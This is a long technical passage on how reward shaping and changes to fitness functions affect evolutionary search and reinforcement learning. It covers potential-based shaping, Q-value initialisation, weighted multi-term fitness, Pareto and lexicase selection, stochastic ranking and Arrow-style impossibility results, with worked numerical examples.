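Given the same random numbers, a rank-based search therefore visits the same candidates with or without shaping, for any potential Φ. The same is true of a search that uses Boltzmann selection or standardised scores, since adding the same constant to every score affects neither. This result is derived from the telescoping sum, not from experiments, and assumes exact arithmetic.

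Suppose robots start in a corridor ten steps from a goal, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. One candidate stops a step short of the goal and another walks the opposite way, so both score 0. To guide evolution, the designer adds a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal divided by ten, and sets it to zero wherever an episode ends. The potential at the start is −1, so both candidates now score 1 and still tie. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the same point about learning agents. If the final potential is zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, so an agent can't tell from its returns how far away it was.

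*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that shaping preserves the order of all policies whether or not the potential is correct. A potential based on a perfect map would therefore help this population no more than one made of random numbers. A change to the fitness function can speed up a comparison-based search only if it changes the result of at least one comparison. Scoring the final distance to the goal would give the two robots different fitness values, but it could also change which policy is best.

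Proportional selection does respond to shaping, because it depends on the ratios between scores. Suppose three policies have returns of 4, 3 and 1.

| Potential of the start | Shaped returns | Selection probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 3, 1 | 0.50, 0.38, 0.13 |
| −10 | 14, 13, 11 | 0.37, 0.34, 0.29 |
| 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.00 |

With a starting potential of 2, the third policy would score −1, which the rule can't handle. The potentials of all other states have no effect, even if they are multiplied by 100, so the starting potential is the only part of Φ that influences selection, and it sets the selection pressure.

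### When candidates get different shifts

The derivation fails if the search runs one episode per candidate and the candidates start in different states. Expected returns still shift by a common amount, as Jenner and colleagues point out, but the return from each candidate's single episode shifts by −Φ(s₀), which depends on that candidate's starting state.

Shaping can improve the comparison between policies evaluated from different starts. Suppose the best possible return is 9 from a start near the goal and 5 from a distant one. Policy A draws the near start and earns 8, while policy B draws the distant start and earns 5. A ranks higher, even though B did as well as possible from its start. If the potential Φ is the best possible return from each state, shaping subtracts 9 from A's return and 5 from B's, leaving −1 for A and 0 for B, so B ranks higher. A poor potential instead adds random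 errors to the scores. Averaging over K independent starts divides the standard deviation of the subtracted term by √K, and giving all candidates the same starts makes this term equal for all of them.

Grześ requires the program to set the last potential to zero when a time limit ends an episode after T steps. Otherwise, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains in the fitness. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) kept the ordinary potential at a limit of 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, the remaining term is at most about 4% of the largest potential, so shaping can change the gap between two policies by at most about 8% of that potential.

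A small leftover can still have a large effect on ranks. In a task with a reward only at the goal, all candidates that run out of time tie at zero. If two of them finish at potentials of −0.2 and −0.9, their leftovers are about −0.008 and −0.035, so the one that finished closer to the goal ranks higher. Shaping guides the population here only because the program breaks the condition that makes shaping harmless. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* deliberately relaxes the same condition to give agents a more lasting incentive to explore.

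The sign of the potential then matters. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's task, the reward for reaching the goal after n steps is 1 − 0.9n/324. If the potentials were positive and a candidate ran out of time at a potential of 0.9, its leftover of 0.035 would exceed the discounted reward of any candidate that took more than about 230 steps to reach the goal.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) includes a three-state test problem in which the best policy reaches the end in two steps and has a value of 0.90 with γ = 0.9. Giving every state a potential of 1, including the terminal one, changes that value to 0.90 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71. The 0.81 is a remainder from the terminal state's potential, which the paper incorrectly describes as "vanishing". With zero potential at the terminal state, the value would be −0.10. The best policy stayed the same under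 all four potentials tested, but the problem has only four deterministic policies.

A mismatch in discounting can do more damage. Suppose the program uses γ in the shaping rewards but takes the plain sum of all rewards as fitness. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar show, the shaping rewards then add up to

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ) · (Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_T)).

The last term depends on the whole path. If potentials are negative, it adds reward for every extra step, and adds more when the robot is farther from the goal. In the robot task, with a starting potential of −1, a robot that stands still for all 324 steps collects 324 · 0.01 = 3.24. A robot that walks steadily to the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1 from shaping and 0.94 from the task, for a total of about 2.04. A rank-based search would therefore rank the robot that stands still above the one that reaches the goal.

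The remedy is to use the same discount factor for the returns and the shaping. *EvIL* (2024), a paper on evolution strategies for imitation learning, discounts neither. At the last step it adds the difference between the first and last potentials, so the shaping rewards sum to zero and every policy's return stays the same.

Revising Φ during a run can also make scores incomparable. In Bahrpeyma's version of the theorem for changing potentials, shaping subtracts a constant from the return, equal to the start state's potential when the episode begins. Candidates scored under the same version of Φ have the same constant subtracted, but a parent's stored score may reflect an older one. Suppose a parent earned 6 when the start state's potential was 0. The potential then rises to 2, and an offspring with a return of 7 gets a shaped score of 5. A method that compares this with the parent's stored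 6 rejects the better policy. Evaluating the parent again or keeping Φ(s₀) fixed prevents this.

Shaping can also affect a population whose members learn during their lifetimes. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya used evolution to choose learning agents' potential-based shaping rewards and settings such as those that control their updates. If fitness measures how well an agent performs after a limited amount of learning, the choice of potential Φ can affect fitness even when only the original rewards count toward it.

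### Shaping as a choice of initial values

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of every action in every state. After each move, the algorithm adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate and r is the reward for that move. A shaping reward becomes part of r, so it can change the agent's next action long before the episode ends and the shaping terms cancel.

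Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this effect is the same as starting with different estimates. If one learner receives shaping rewards, and another doesn't but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) for every action in each state s, then the same experiences change both learners' estimates by the same amount at every update.

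Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, and the agent moves from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 5, with no reward from the task. The first learner's estimates start at zero, and its shaping reward is 0.9 · 5 − 2 = 2.5, so its estimate rises to 1.25. The second learner gets no reward, but its estimates start at 2 and 5. The term in square brackets is again 0.9 · 5 − 2 = 2.5, so its estimate rises from 2 to 3.25.

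The proof is by induction. If the two tables differ by Φ(s) before an update, the second learner's higher estimates add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first learner's shaping reward, to its bracket. The two brackets are therefore equal, so the tables still differ by Φ(s) after the update.

With equal updates, the two learners choose each action with the same probability if their choices depend only on the differences between the actions' estimated values in the current state. This condition holds for greedy selection, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, for ε-greedy selection, which does the same except for a fixed share of random actions, and for a Boltzmann policy. If the learners also use the same random numbers, their runs are identical.

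Shaping can therefore speed up or slow down Q-learning. Wiewiora warns that initial estimates that are too low can make the time needed to find a goal exponential in the size of the problem, while estimates that are too high keep it polynomial in deterministic environments. Someone with a small table of states can use the potentials as initial estimates instead of adding shaping rewards.

An evolutionary search that receives only returns has no estimates for individual states, so a potential has nothing comparable to initialise. A theory of learning that considers only returns also leaves out the effect of shaping. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) measures how easily ε-greedy exploration can improve a policy. In the tabular case, this measure depends on the rewards only through the policies' returns, so shaping doesn't change it. The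 paper calls this surprising because shaping works well in practice. Wiewiora's theorem suggests an explanation, which is that shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates.

The equivalence holds for tabular Q-learning and related methods that update their estimates after each step. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it holds for arbitrary learning rules, neural networks or agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of their estimates. The equivalence fails if Φ changes during training.

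### Raising or lowering every potential

Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state has almost no effect on the populations described above. It lowers each return by c, which matters only under proportional selection and similar rules. For a Q-learner, adding the constant is equivalent to raising all the initial estimates by c.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much an agent's initial value estimates can matter. They used the optimal value of each state as the potential in a grid of 25 by 25 cells. The best action then always earns a shaped reward of zero, and every other action earns less. An agent with initial estimates of 0 learned quickly, but with initial estimates of 1 or −1 it failed to converge within 100,000 steps, even though the potential contained the full solution.

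If the estimates start too high, every action disappoints, and the agent has to try all of them. If they start too low, the first action it tries looks better than the untried ones, even if it leads away from the goal. At the first update, an estimate rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the initial estimate. Müller and Kudenko therefore shift every non-terminal potential by b/(γ − 1), which adds b to the reward for every move between non-terminal states. If the task pays a constant reward r per step, they choose

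b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

The estimate then rises after a move with a positive shaping reward and falls after a move with a negative one.

They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95 and five runs per setting, with a potential based on the distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, they tried initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each estimate, only the matching b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

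When every step had a reward of −1, the matching b again worked best, but some runs never found the goal. With Q₀ = 0, the formula gives b = 1 and lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Terminal potentials must stay at zero, so the final move of an episode gets an extra reward of 20, even if the episode ends because time runs out. Some agents kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had been cut off. A population would not have this problem, because every episode's return would contain the same extra amount.

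Müller and Kudenko also trained neural networks on two standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the penalty, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright. Shaping helped when b was zero or negative, but performance stayed close to zero when b was positive. These results agree with the direction of the formula, although a neural network's initial estimates vary and can change before the agent visits a state.

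### Walls, lava and a small field of view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested shaping with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that trains a neural network to choose actions. A second network, the critic, predicts the return. PPO evaluates each action by comparing the rewards that follow it with the critic's predictions.

They used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent has to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single opening in either a wall or a line of lava. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells near it. They did 160 runs of three million steps each, ten for each combination of task, view and reward, and registered their main comparisons in advance.

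One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. Both were scaled to −1 at the start. The table gives the success rate averaged over training and, for the lava task, the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
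| Lava, 7 × 7: success | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5: success | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7: success | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5: success | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Lava, 7 × 7: early deaths | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| Lava, 5 × 5: early deaths | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views. The evidence is strong for the small view (p = 0.007 after correction for multiple comparisons) and borderline for the large one (p = 0.0499). Without shaping, trained agents mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening, and the shortest path leads through it. The straight-line potential didn't detectably help on this task, and it slowed learning on the wall task with the small view (p = 0.002). Part of the shortest-path potential's advantage may come from extra information, since the program computes it from the full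 map, which the agent never sees. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not separate the effect of this information from the effect of shaping itself.

The early deaths follow from setting terminal potentials to zero. A step into lava from a state s earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is positive because the potentials are negative. Halfway along the straight line to the goal, this reward is about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal have the same discounted shaping total of 1, so lava is never the better choice and ranking a population by discounted returns would not favour entering it. PPO, however, reacts to the individual rewards before its critic has learned to predict them.

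Lowering the potential of cells next to the lava did not detectably help. This change can't penalise the fatal step itself, and it raises −Φ(s) for that step.

Another 20 runs, all with the larger view, used a bonus that was not potential-based. It rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance but did not penalize moving away. None of these agents learned either task. An agent can move back and forth between two neighbouring cells in six actions, including turns, and repeating this forever can yield a discounted bonus of about 2.0, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. The trained agents looped in almost every episode. This kind of bonus changes the returns themselves, so it could mislead an evolving population as well.

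Some agents also failed to learn with a valid potential. On the wall task with the small view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. In these runs, episodes that ran out of time collected an undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal. The small positive reward for standing still seemed a likely cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore raised all non-terminal potentials by 1, which turned that reward into a penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned, so this reward alone can't explain the failures.

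The critic may be part of the problem. If its predictions fall by exactly Φ(s) in every state, the shaping terms cancel and PPO evaluates each action as it would without shaping. This is the counterpart, for agents with a critic, of Wiewiora's result. But here Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map, and the critic has to estimate it from a few nearby cells. The program also rescaled rewards during training, which makes the cancellation only approximate. Khabibullaev and Dandekar mention both as possible causes but tested neither, and they used a single PPO configuration throughout.

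## Fitness built from several terms

When fitness is the sum of several measurements, applying a strictly increasing transformation to the total does not affect rank-based selection, but applying the same transformation to one term can change which candidate wins.

### Speed plus safety

Suppose an engineer scores robot controllers by

fitness = speed + w · safety,

where the weight w is positive. Controller A has a speed of 10 and a safety score of 2, or (10, 2) for short. B is (6, 5) and C is (0, 8). Their totals are 10 + 2w, 6 + 5w and 8w, so A wins if w is below 4/3, B wins between 4/3 and 2, and C wins above 2. At w = 1.3, A beats B by 12.6 to 12.5. At w = 1.4, B beats A by 13 to 12.8, so a small change in the weight replaces a fast, rather unsafe controller with a much slower and safer one.

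The next table keeps w at 1.5 and changes the formula in other ways.

| Change | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13.5 | 12 | B |
| Cube the total | 2,197 | 2,460 | 1,728 | B |
| Add 100 to speed | 113 | 113.5 | 112 | B |
| Double speed | 23 | 19.5 | 12 | A |
| Take the square root of speed | 6.2 | 9.9 | 12 | C |

Adding a constant to one term doesn't change the ranking because it raises every total equally. Doubling speed changes the ranking in the same way as halving w to 0.75. Switching from metres per second to kilometres per hour multiplies speed by 3.6, which also makes A win. Taking the square root of speed shrinks the gap between B and C from 6 to about 2.4, while C's safety advantage still adds 4.5 points.

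### Switching weights

Let x and y be two candidates with speeds s and safety scores q, where x is faster and y is safer. They tie when s_x + w·q_x = s_y + w·q_y. Solving for w gives their *switching weight*:

w* = (s_x − s_y)/(q_y − q_x).

The faster candidate wins when the weight is below w*, and the safer one wins when it is above. If one candidate is better on both terms, no positive weight can reverse their order. The switching weights are 4/3 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 5/3 for A and C. The switch between A and C doesn't affect the overall winner, because B beats both at that weight.

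Switching weights give a simple measure of how fragile a fitness balance is: the percentage by which w can change before another candidate wins. At w = 1.5, B keeps its lead until w falls by 11% or rises by 33%. A percentage is better than an absolute difference because it doesn't depend on units. If safety scores become ten times larger and the designer divides w by ten to compensate, the switching weights also fall to a tenth, and the percentages stay the same. However, the percentages are based only on known candidates, and a search may later find one with a closer switching weight.

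Even when a small change in weight would change the winner, picking the wrong candidate may do little harm. The gap between the totals of y and x is (q_y − q_x)(w − w*), which is small near w*. If the right weight is 1.4 and the engineer uses 1.3, the search picks A, which is only 0.2 points worse than B by the right formula. The mistake matters much more if the formula omits a requirement, such as a minimum safety score of 4.

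Some candidates can't win at any weight. A fourth controller, D = (3, 6), is safer than B and faster than C, but it beats B only if w is above 3 and beats C only if w is below 1.5. Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem that Mannion and colleagues used, has eight such solutions. A submarine can reach any of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take more steps. With their list of treasures and a fitness of w · treasure − steps, the best choice changes only once as w increases. At w = 18/123, or about 0.15, it switches from a treasure worth 1 that takes one step to a treasure worth 124 that takes 19 steps.

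Mannion and colleagues also changed the treasure values so that each of the ten can win. In this version, the winner changes to the next treasure at nine weights between 0.06 and 1. They trained Q-learning agents with 100 different weightings. The agents found only the two extreme solutions in the original version, but all ten in the modified one.

### Terms scaled by the current population

One way to avoid choosing units is to standardise each term over the current population. Multiplying the resulting fitness by the standard deviation of speed and dropping constants shows that it ranks candidates in the same way as

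speed + w · (σ_speed/σ_safety) · safety.

The real weight therefore depends on how much the current candidates vary on each term. For A, B and C, the standard deviations on the two terms are 4.11 and 2.45. With w = 1, the real weight is 1.68, and B wins.

Adding E = (5, 0), which is slower and less safe than both A and B, changes the standard deviations to 3.56 and 3.03. The real weight falls to 1.18, and the winner changes from B to A, even though E itself can't win at any positive weight. Scaling each term by its range has the same problem. The real weight is 10/6 without E and 10/8 with it, so the winner again changes from B to A.

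The balance can also drift during a run. If the candidates in a population become almost equally safe, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in safety and 4 in speed, the real weight on safety is 400, so tiny differences in safety outweigh large differences in speed. Computing the means and standard deviations once, from a fixed set of candidates, prevents the drift, but the weight then depends on which set is used.

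Replacing each term by its rank and averaging the ranks gives a result that doesn't depend on the terms' units, or change when each term undergoes its own strictly increasing transformation. But ranks depend on who else is in the population. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Beyond Arrow* with results from HELM MMLU, which tests language models on 57 subjects and records several measures for each. For high-school world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, answer time and answer length. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of it. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time but not GPT-3.5's. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

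### Pareto dominance

Other methods never add the terms together. One candidate *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every term and better on at least one. The Pareto set consists of the candidates that no other dominates. Applying a strictly increasing function to each term, even a different function for each, changes neither dominance nor the Pareto set. A and B both dominate E, but none of A, B, C and D dominates another.

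Dominance alone therefore doesn't rank those four candidates, and it ranks fewer pairs as terms are added. If two candidates have independent random scores on T terms, without ties, the probability that one dominates the other is 2^(1−T), which is 50% for two terms and about 0.2% for ten. Methods based on dominance need another rule to choose among unranked candidates, and common rules use distances.

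NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm of this kind, prefers candidates with a larger *crowding distance*. For each term, it takes the gap between a candidate's two neighbours, divides it by the range of the term, and adds up the results. Candidates at the ends of the range always get priority. In order of speed, the four controllers are A, B, D and C, so the crowding distances of the two in the middle are

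B: (10 − 3)/10 + (6 − 2)/6 = 1.37,

D: (6 − 0)/10 + (8 − 5)/6 = 1.10.

If there is room for only one of B and D, B survives. Doubling speed changes nothing, because the range doubles too. Taking the square root of speed, however, gives B a crowding distance of 1.12 and D a crowding distance of 1.27, so D survives instead.

Another common rule uses *hypervolume*. With two terms, this is the area of all score pairs that lie above a chosen reference point and that some candidate in the set equals or dominates. A method can then keep the candidates that add the most area not covered by any other candidate. For the set A, B and C with reference point (0, 0), A adds 8, B adds 18 and C adds 0. Moving the reference point to (−10, 0) raises C's added area to 30 and leaves the other two unchanged, so C goes from least valuable to most valuable.

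Rescaling a term together with its reference value multiplies every area by the same factor, so their order stays the same. A nonlinear rescaling can change the order. If the designer squares speed and measures areas from (0, 0), A adds 128 and B adds 108, so A becomes the most valuable of the three.

### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection was designed for evolving programs, where each test case can count as a separate term. To pick one parent, the method puts the terms in random order and keeps only the candidates that score best on the first term. From these it keeps the best on the second term, and so on, until only one candidate remains or every term has been used. If several candidates remain, it picks one at random.

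All these steps compare values only within a single term. Given the same random numbers, the method therefore picks the same parents even if each term goes through a different strictly increasing transformation. In the speed and safety example, it picks A when speed comes first and C when safety comes first. It never picks B, which the weighted sum ranks first at w = 1.5.

*A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues, 2017) proves that every parent chosen in this way is non-dominated and has the best score in the population on at least one term. If x dominates y, x survives every step that y survives, and y is eventually removed on the term where x is strictly better. The chosen parent must also be among the best on whichever term came first. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) states the same result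 for scores that are maximised.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. La Cava and colleagues discuss an example with five programs and four test cases. One program ties for the lowest average error, is non-dominated, and ties for the best result on one case, but lexicase selection never picks it. Another has only the fourth-lowest average error but the highest chance of selection, 33%, because no other program does as well on one of the cases. Tournaments of two based on average error would pick the first program 28% of the time and the second 12%.

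The method suits problems with many test cases better than fitness functions with two terms, which allow at most two different score pairs to be selected from a given population. It also works poorly when scores are continuous, because exact ties are rare and the first term usually decides the selection alone. ε-lexicase selection therefore keeps all candidates within a tolerance ε of the best score. La Cava and colleagues set ε separately for each term, as the median distance of the population's scores from their median. They report that this version outperformed several other selection methods on regression problems.

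The tolerance, ε, makes scale matter again. In the simplest version, the program computes each term's ε once per generation and marks every candidate as passing or failing each term. For A, B and C, ε is 4 for speed and 3 for safety. A and B pass on speed, and B and C pass on safety, so only B passes both. The table gives the selection probabilities.

| Method and population | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
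| Lexicase | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| ε-lexicase | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ε-lexicase, speed squared | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| ε-lexicase, E added | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Doubling speed would also double its tolerance, so separate positive affine transformations of the terms don't affect ε-lexicase selection. Squaring speed changes the relative gaps, so B no longer passes on speed. Adding E, which two other candidates dominate, lowers both tolerances to 2.5. B then fails both terms and can't be selected, though it was certain to be selected before.

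### Stochastic ranking

Sometimes one of the terms is a requirement. Suppose the engineer wants the fastest controller with a safety score of at least 7. A common approach subtracts a penalty:

fitness = speed − r · (shortfall in safety)².

The squared shortfalls are 25 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. A wins if the penalty coefficient r is below 4/21 (about 0.19), B wins between 4/21 and 1.5, and C wins above 1.5. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, call these thresholds critical penalty coefficients. Below the lowest threshold, the penalty has no effect on the ranking. Above the highest, the ranking depends only on the penalty, and speed can only break ties. Both thresholds depend on the current population, so a coefficient that balances the two terms in one generation may not do so in the next.

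Runarsson and Yao therefore replaced r with a probability P. Their method starts from a random order and repeatedly goes through the list, comparing neighbours:

- If both candidates meet the requirement, the faster one goes first.
- Otherwise, the method compares them by speed with probability P and by shortfall with probability 1 − P.

The procedure stops when a complete pass changes nothing, or after as many passes as there are candidates. The best candidates on the list then produce the next generation.

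With P = 0.45 and at most three passes, this procedure puts A first 28% of the time, B 33% and C 39%. These percentages stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of speed or of the shortfall, such as a change of units, as long as the program can still tell which candidates have no shortfall. A later chapter, *Constrained evolutionary optimization*, generalises the point and argues that choosing a penalty method amounts to choosing a selection scheme.

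Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 standard problems with 30 runs each. At P = 0.45, it did better on most of them than a penalty whose coefficient grew on a fixed schedule. At P = 0, where any candidate that breaks a requirement ranks below all those that break none, it did worse on six problems and about the same on the rest. At P = 0.475, results improved on most problems, but on one of them only 6 of the 30 runs found any permitted solution. Although P has no units, a small change in it can determine whether the search succeeds.

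Scale also matters again when there are several requirements, because the method adds up their squared shortfalls. Suppose one candidate's only shortfall is 3 metres and another's is 2 kilograms. The sums are 9 and 4, so ranking by shortfall puts the second candidate first. If the program records weight in half-kilograms, the second sum becomes 16 and the order reverses.

Requirements that a quantity h must equal exactly zero need a tolerance. The course slides *Constraint-Handling* (2013) give the usual replacement,

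|h(x)| − ε ≤ 0.

On one problem with such requirements, where the goal was to minimize cost, Runarsson and Yao's method found a solution with a cost of 5,126.497, slightly below the true minimum of 5,126.498. This was possible because the tolerance allowed the solution to break the requirements slightly.

### Why full invariance makes one term dictate

Each of these methods lacks some property that a weighted sum has. Suppose a ranking of candidates must be complete and free of cycles for all possible scores. The order of two candidates must depend only on their own scores, and a candidate that is better on every term must rank higher. If the ranking must also stay the same when each term undergoes its own strictly increasing transformation, then a single term must determine the order of any two candidates that differ on it.

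To prove this for two terms, suppose candidate A has speed 10 and safety 2, and candidate B has speed 6 and safety 5. For any other pair in which one candidate is faster and the other safer, some strictly increasing function turns the speeds 10 and 6 into that pair's speeds, and another turns the safety scores 2 and 5 into its safety scores. Since these functions can't change the ranking, either all such pairs tie, the faster candidate always wins, or the safer one always wins.

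They can't all tie, because A and (11, 3) would then both tie with C = (0, 8). In a ranking without cycles, A would therefore tie with (11, 3), even though (11, 3) is better on both terms.

Suppose the faster candidate always wins when its rival is safer. Then it also wins when the two are equally safe. For example, with scores written as (speed, safety), (6, 5) beats (5.5, 6) because it is faster, and (5.5, 6) beats (5, 5) on both terms, so (6, 5) beats (5, 5). Speed therefore determines every comparison except exact ties in speed, and a speed advantage of 0.001 outweighs any loss of safety. If the safer candidate always wins when its rival is faster, safety determines the outcome in the same way.

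The designer used w to express how much speed one point of safety is worth. Transforming each term separately can change that rate to any positive value, so a ranking that stays the same under all such transformations can't depend on the rate.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the general theorem in 1950 for voters who rank three or more alternatives. Gordienko and colleagues apply it to benchmarks, treating measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters and models as the alternatives. The proof above also treats candidates only as lists of scores. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* cites an earlier result that justifies this step. That result requires at least three alternatives, no restriction on possible scores, comparisons that depend only on the scores of the two alternatives involved, and a tie between any two that score equally on every term. *Arrovian juntas* describes the only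 rules that remain under Arrow's conditions, which are lexicographic. They rank by one term, use a second only to break ties in the first, and so on.

Terms can be traded off against each other if the ranking has to be invariant under fewer changes. Tsui and Weymark, in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (1997), require only that the ranking stay the same when the units of each term change. If all scores are positive and the ranking is continuous, it must come from a weighted product such as speed · safety^w. With w = 1, the products are 20 for A, 30 for B and 0 for C. Doubling speed doubles all three, so B still ranks first. Squaring speed changes them to 200, 180 and 0, which puts A first. If scores can be positive or negative, even this weaker requirement forces one term to dictate the ranking, as Nebel also explains.

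The other methods avoid the theorem by dropping different conditions. The weighted sum depends on the scale of each term. Average ranks depend on which other candidates are present, and Pareto dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Lexicase selection and stochastic ranking leave the result partly to chance.

Majority voting among the terms can produce cycles. For the formal logic questions in HELM MMLU, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

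A consistent ranking is possible if it doesn't have to work for all possible scores. Suppose the candidates can be placed along a line so that each term has a single best point and gets worse in both directions from it. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, provided the number of terms is odd and there are no ties within them. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and the single-peak condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them. A designer can't be sure in advance that it will hold, because an evolving population keeps producing new candidates.

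### Shaping several rewards

Potential-based shaping avoids the problems of rescaling a term. Mannion and colleagues extend the single-reward theorem to agents with several rewards, each with its own potential Φ_c. If the potentials are zero where episodes end, shaping lowers every policy's expected return on term c by Φ_c(s₀), where s₀ is the fixed starting state. This preserves all comparisons within a term, and therefore the set of non-dominated policies.

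The trade-offs in a weighted sum also stay the same. Suppose A, B and C are policies and the starting potentials are 3 for speed and −1 for safety. Their scores become (7, 3), (3, 6) and (−3, 9). The differences between the scores are unchanged, so the switching weights are still 4/3 and 2.

When fitness is a product of terms, adding a constant to one term can change the winner. If the starting potential for speed is −20, every speed rises by 20, and the products of speed and safety become 60 for A, 130 for B and 160 for C. The winner changes from B to C. The winner under hypervolume can also change if the reference point doesn't move with the scores.

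If an agent's goal is a non-linear combination of returns, the best policy must depend on the rewards received so far as well as the current state, as Vamplew and Foale (2026) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. When the goal is the product of two returns, for example, the value of another point on one depends on how much the agent has already earned on the other. The record of past rewards should contain the original rewards, because after t steps the shaped total for term c differs from the original by γ^tΦ_c(s_t) − Φ_c(s₀), which cancels only partly before the episode ends.

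Mannion and colleagues tested shaping on Deep Sea Treasure with a helpful potential, which was high near valuable treasures, and a misleading one, which drew the agent towards an empty corner. The first sped up learning and the second slowed it down, but the final set of solutions was the same as without shaping. With the helpful potential, agents on the original version also tried more of the intermediate solutions during training. They still settled on the two extremes, because shaping doesn't change which solution has the highest weighted sum, and the intermediate solutions don't have the highest sum at any weighting.

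With several agents, shaping can affect the balance between terms. Mannion and colleagues had nine agents each control a power generator, while a tenth generator covered the remaining demand. The agents shared a reward that used fixed weights to combine fuel cost, emissions and a penalty for exceeding the tenth generator's limits. One shaping potential encouraged high output from all nine agents, another encouraged low output from all nine, and a third encouraged low output from four and high output from the other five. The table shows averages over 30 runs for the second half of 480,000 simulated hours.

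| Potential | Fuel cost, billion dollars | Emissions, billion pounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 4.06 |
| High output | 27.5 | 3.89 |
| Mixed | 28.0 | 3.82 |
| Low output | 29.6 | 5.68 |

The high-output potential gave the lowest cost and the mixed potential the lowest emissions, although the weights were the same throughout. Shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach, as in other games with several agents. Mannion and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect deliberately to favour one term over another. A designer who adds shaping only to speed up learning may unintentionally shift the balance between cost and emissions.

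## Testing whether a fitness change alters the outcome

The earlier theorems often show whether an edit to a fitness function alters the outcome. They apply only if the program satisfies their assumptions, so checking an edit requires both finding a theorem that covers it and testing the implementation.

### From the edit to a theorem

The first step is to identify whether the edit changes the total score that selection uses, one term of that score, or the reward for each step. The table shows what each kind of edit preserves.

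| Edit | What stays the same | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly increasing function of the total | The run of a comparison-based method | Whether it acts before or after averaging over noise |
| Total times a positive number, plus a constant | Also the run of a method that standardises scores | Whether anything else reads the scores |
| Constant added to one term | The ranking by a weighted sum | That no other part multiplies the terms |
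| Strictly increasing function of one term | The Pareto set, but often not the weighted ranking | The switching weights |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) added to each reward | The ranking of policies by expected return | The final potential and the discount factor |

Some edits to rewards fit none of these rows. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that, in a known environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, redistribution over next states, or a combination of these. The result assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, every state is reachable, and γ is below 1. Any other edit changes the order of at least two policies, or creates or breaks a tie, though a search may never compare those two policies.

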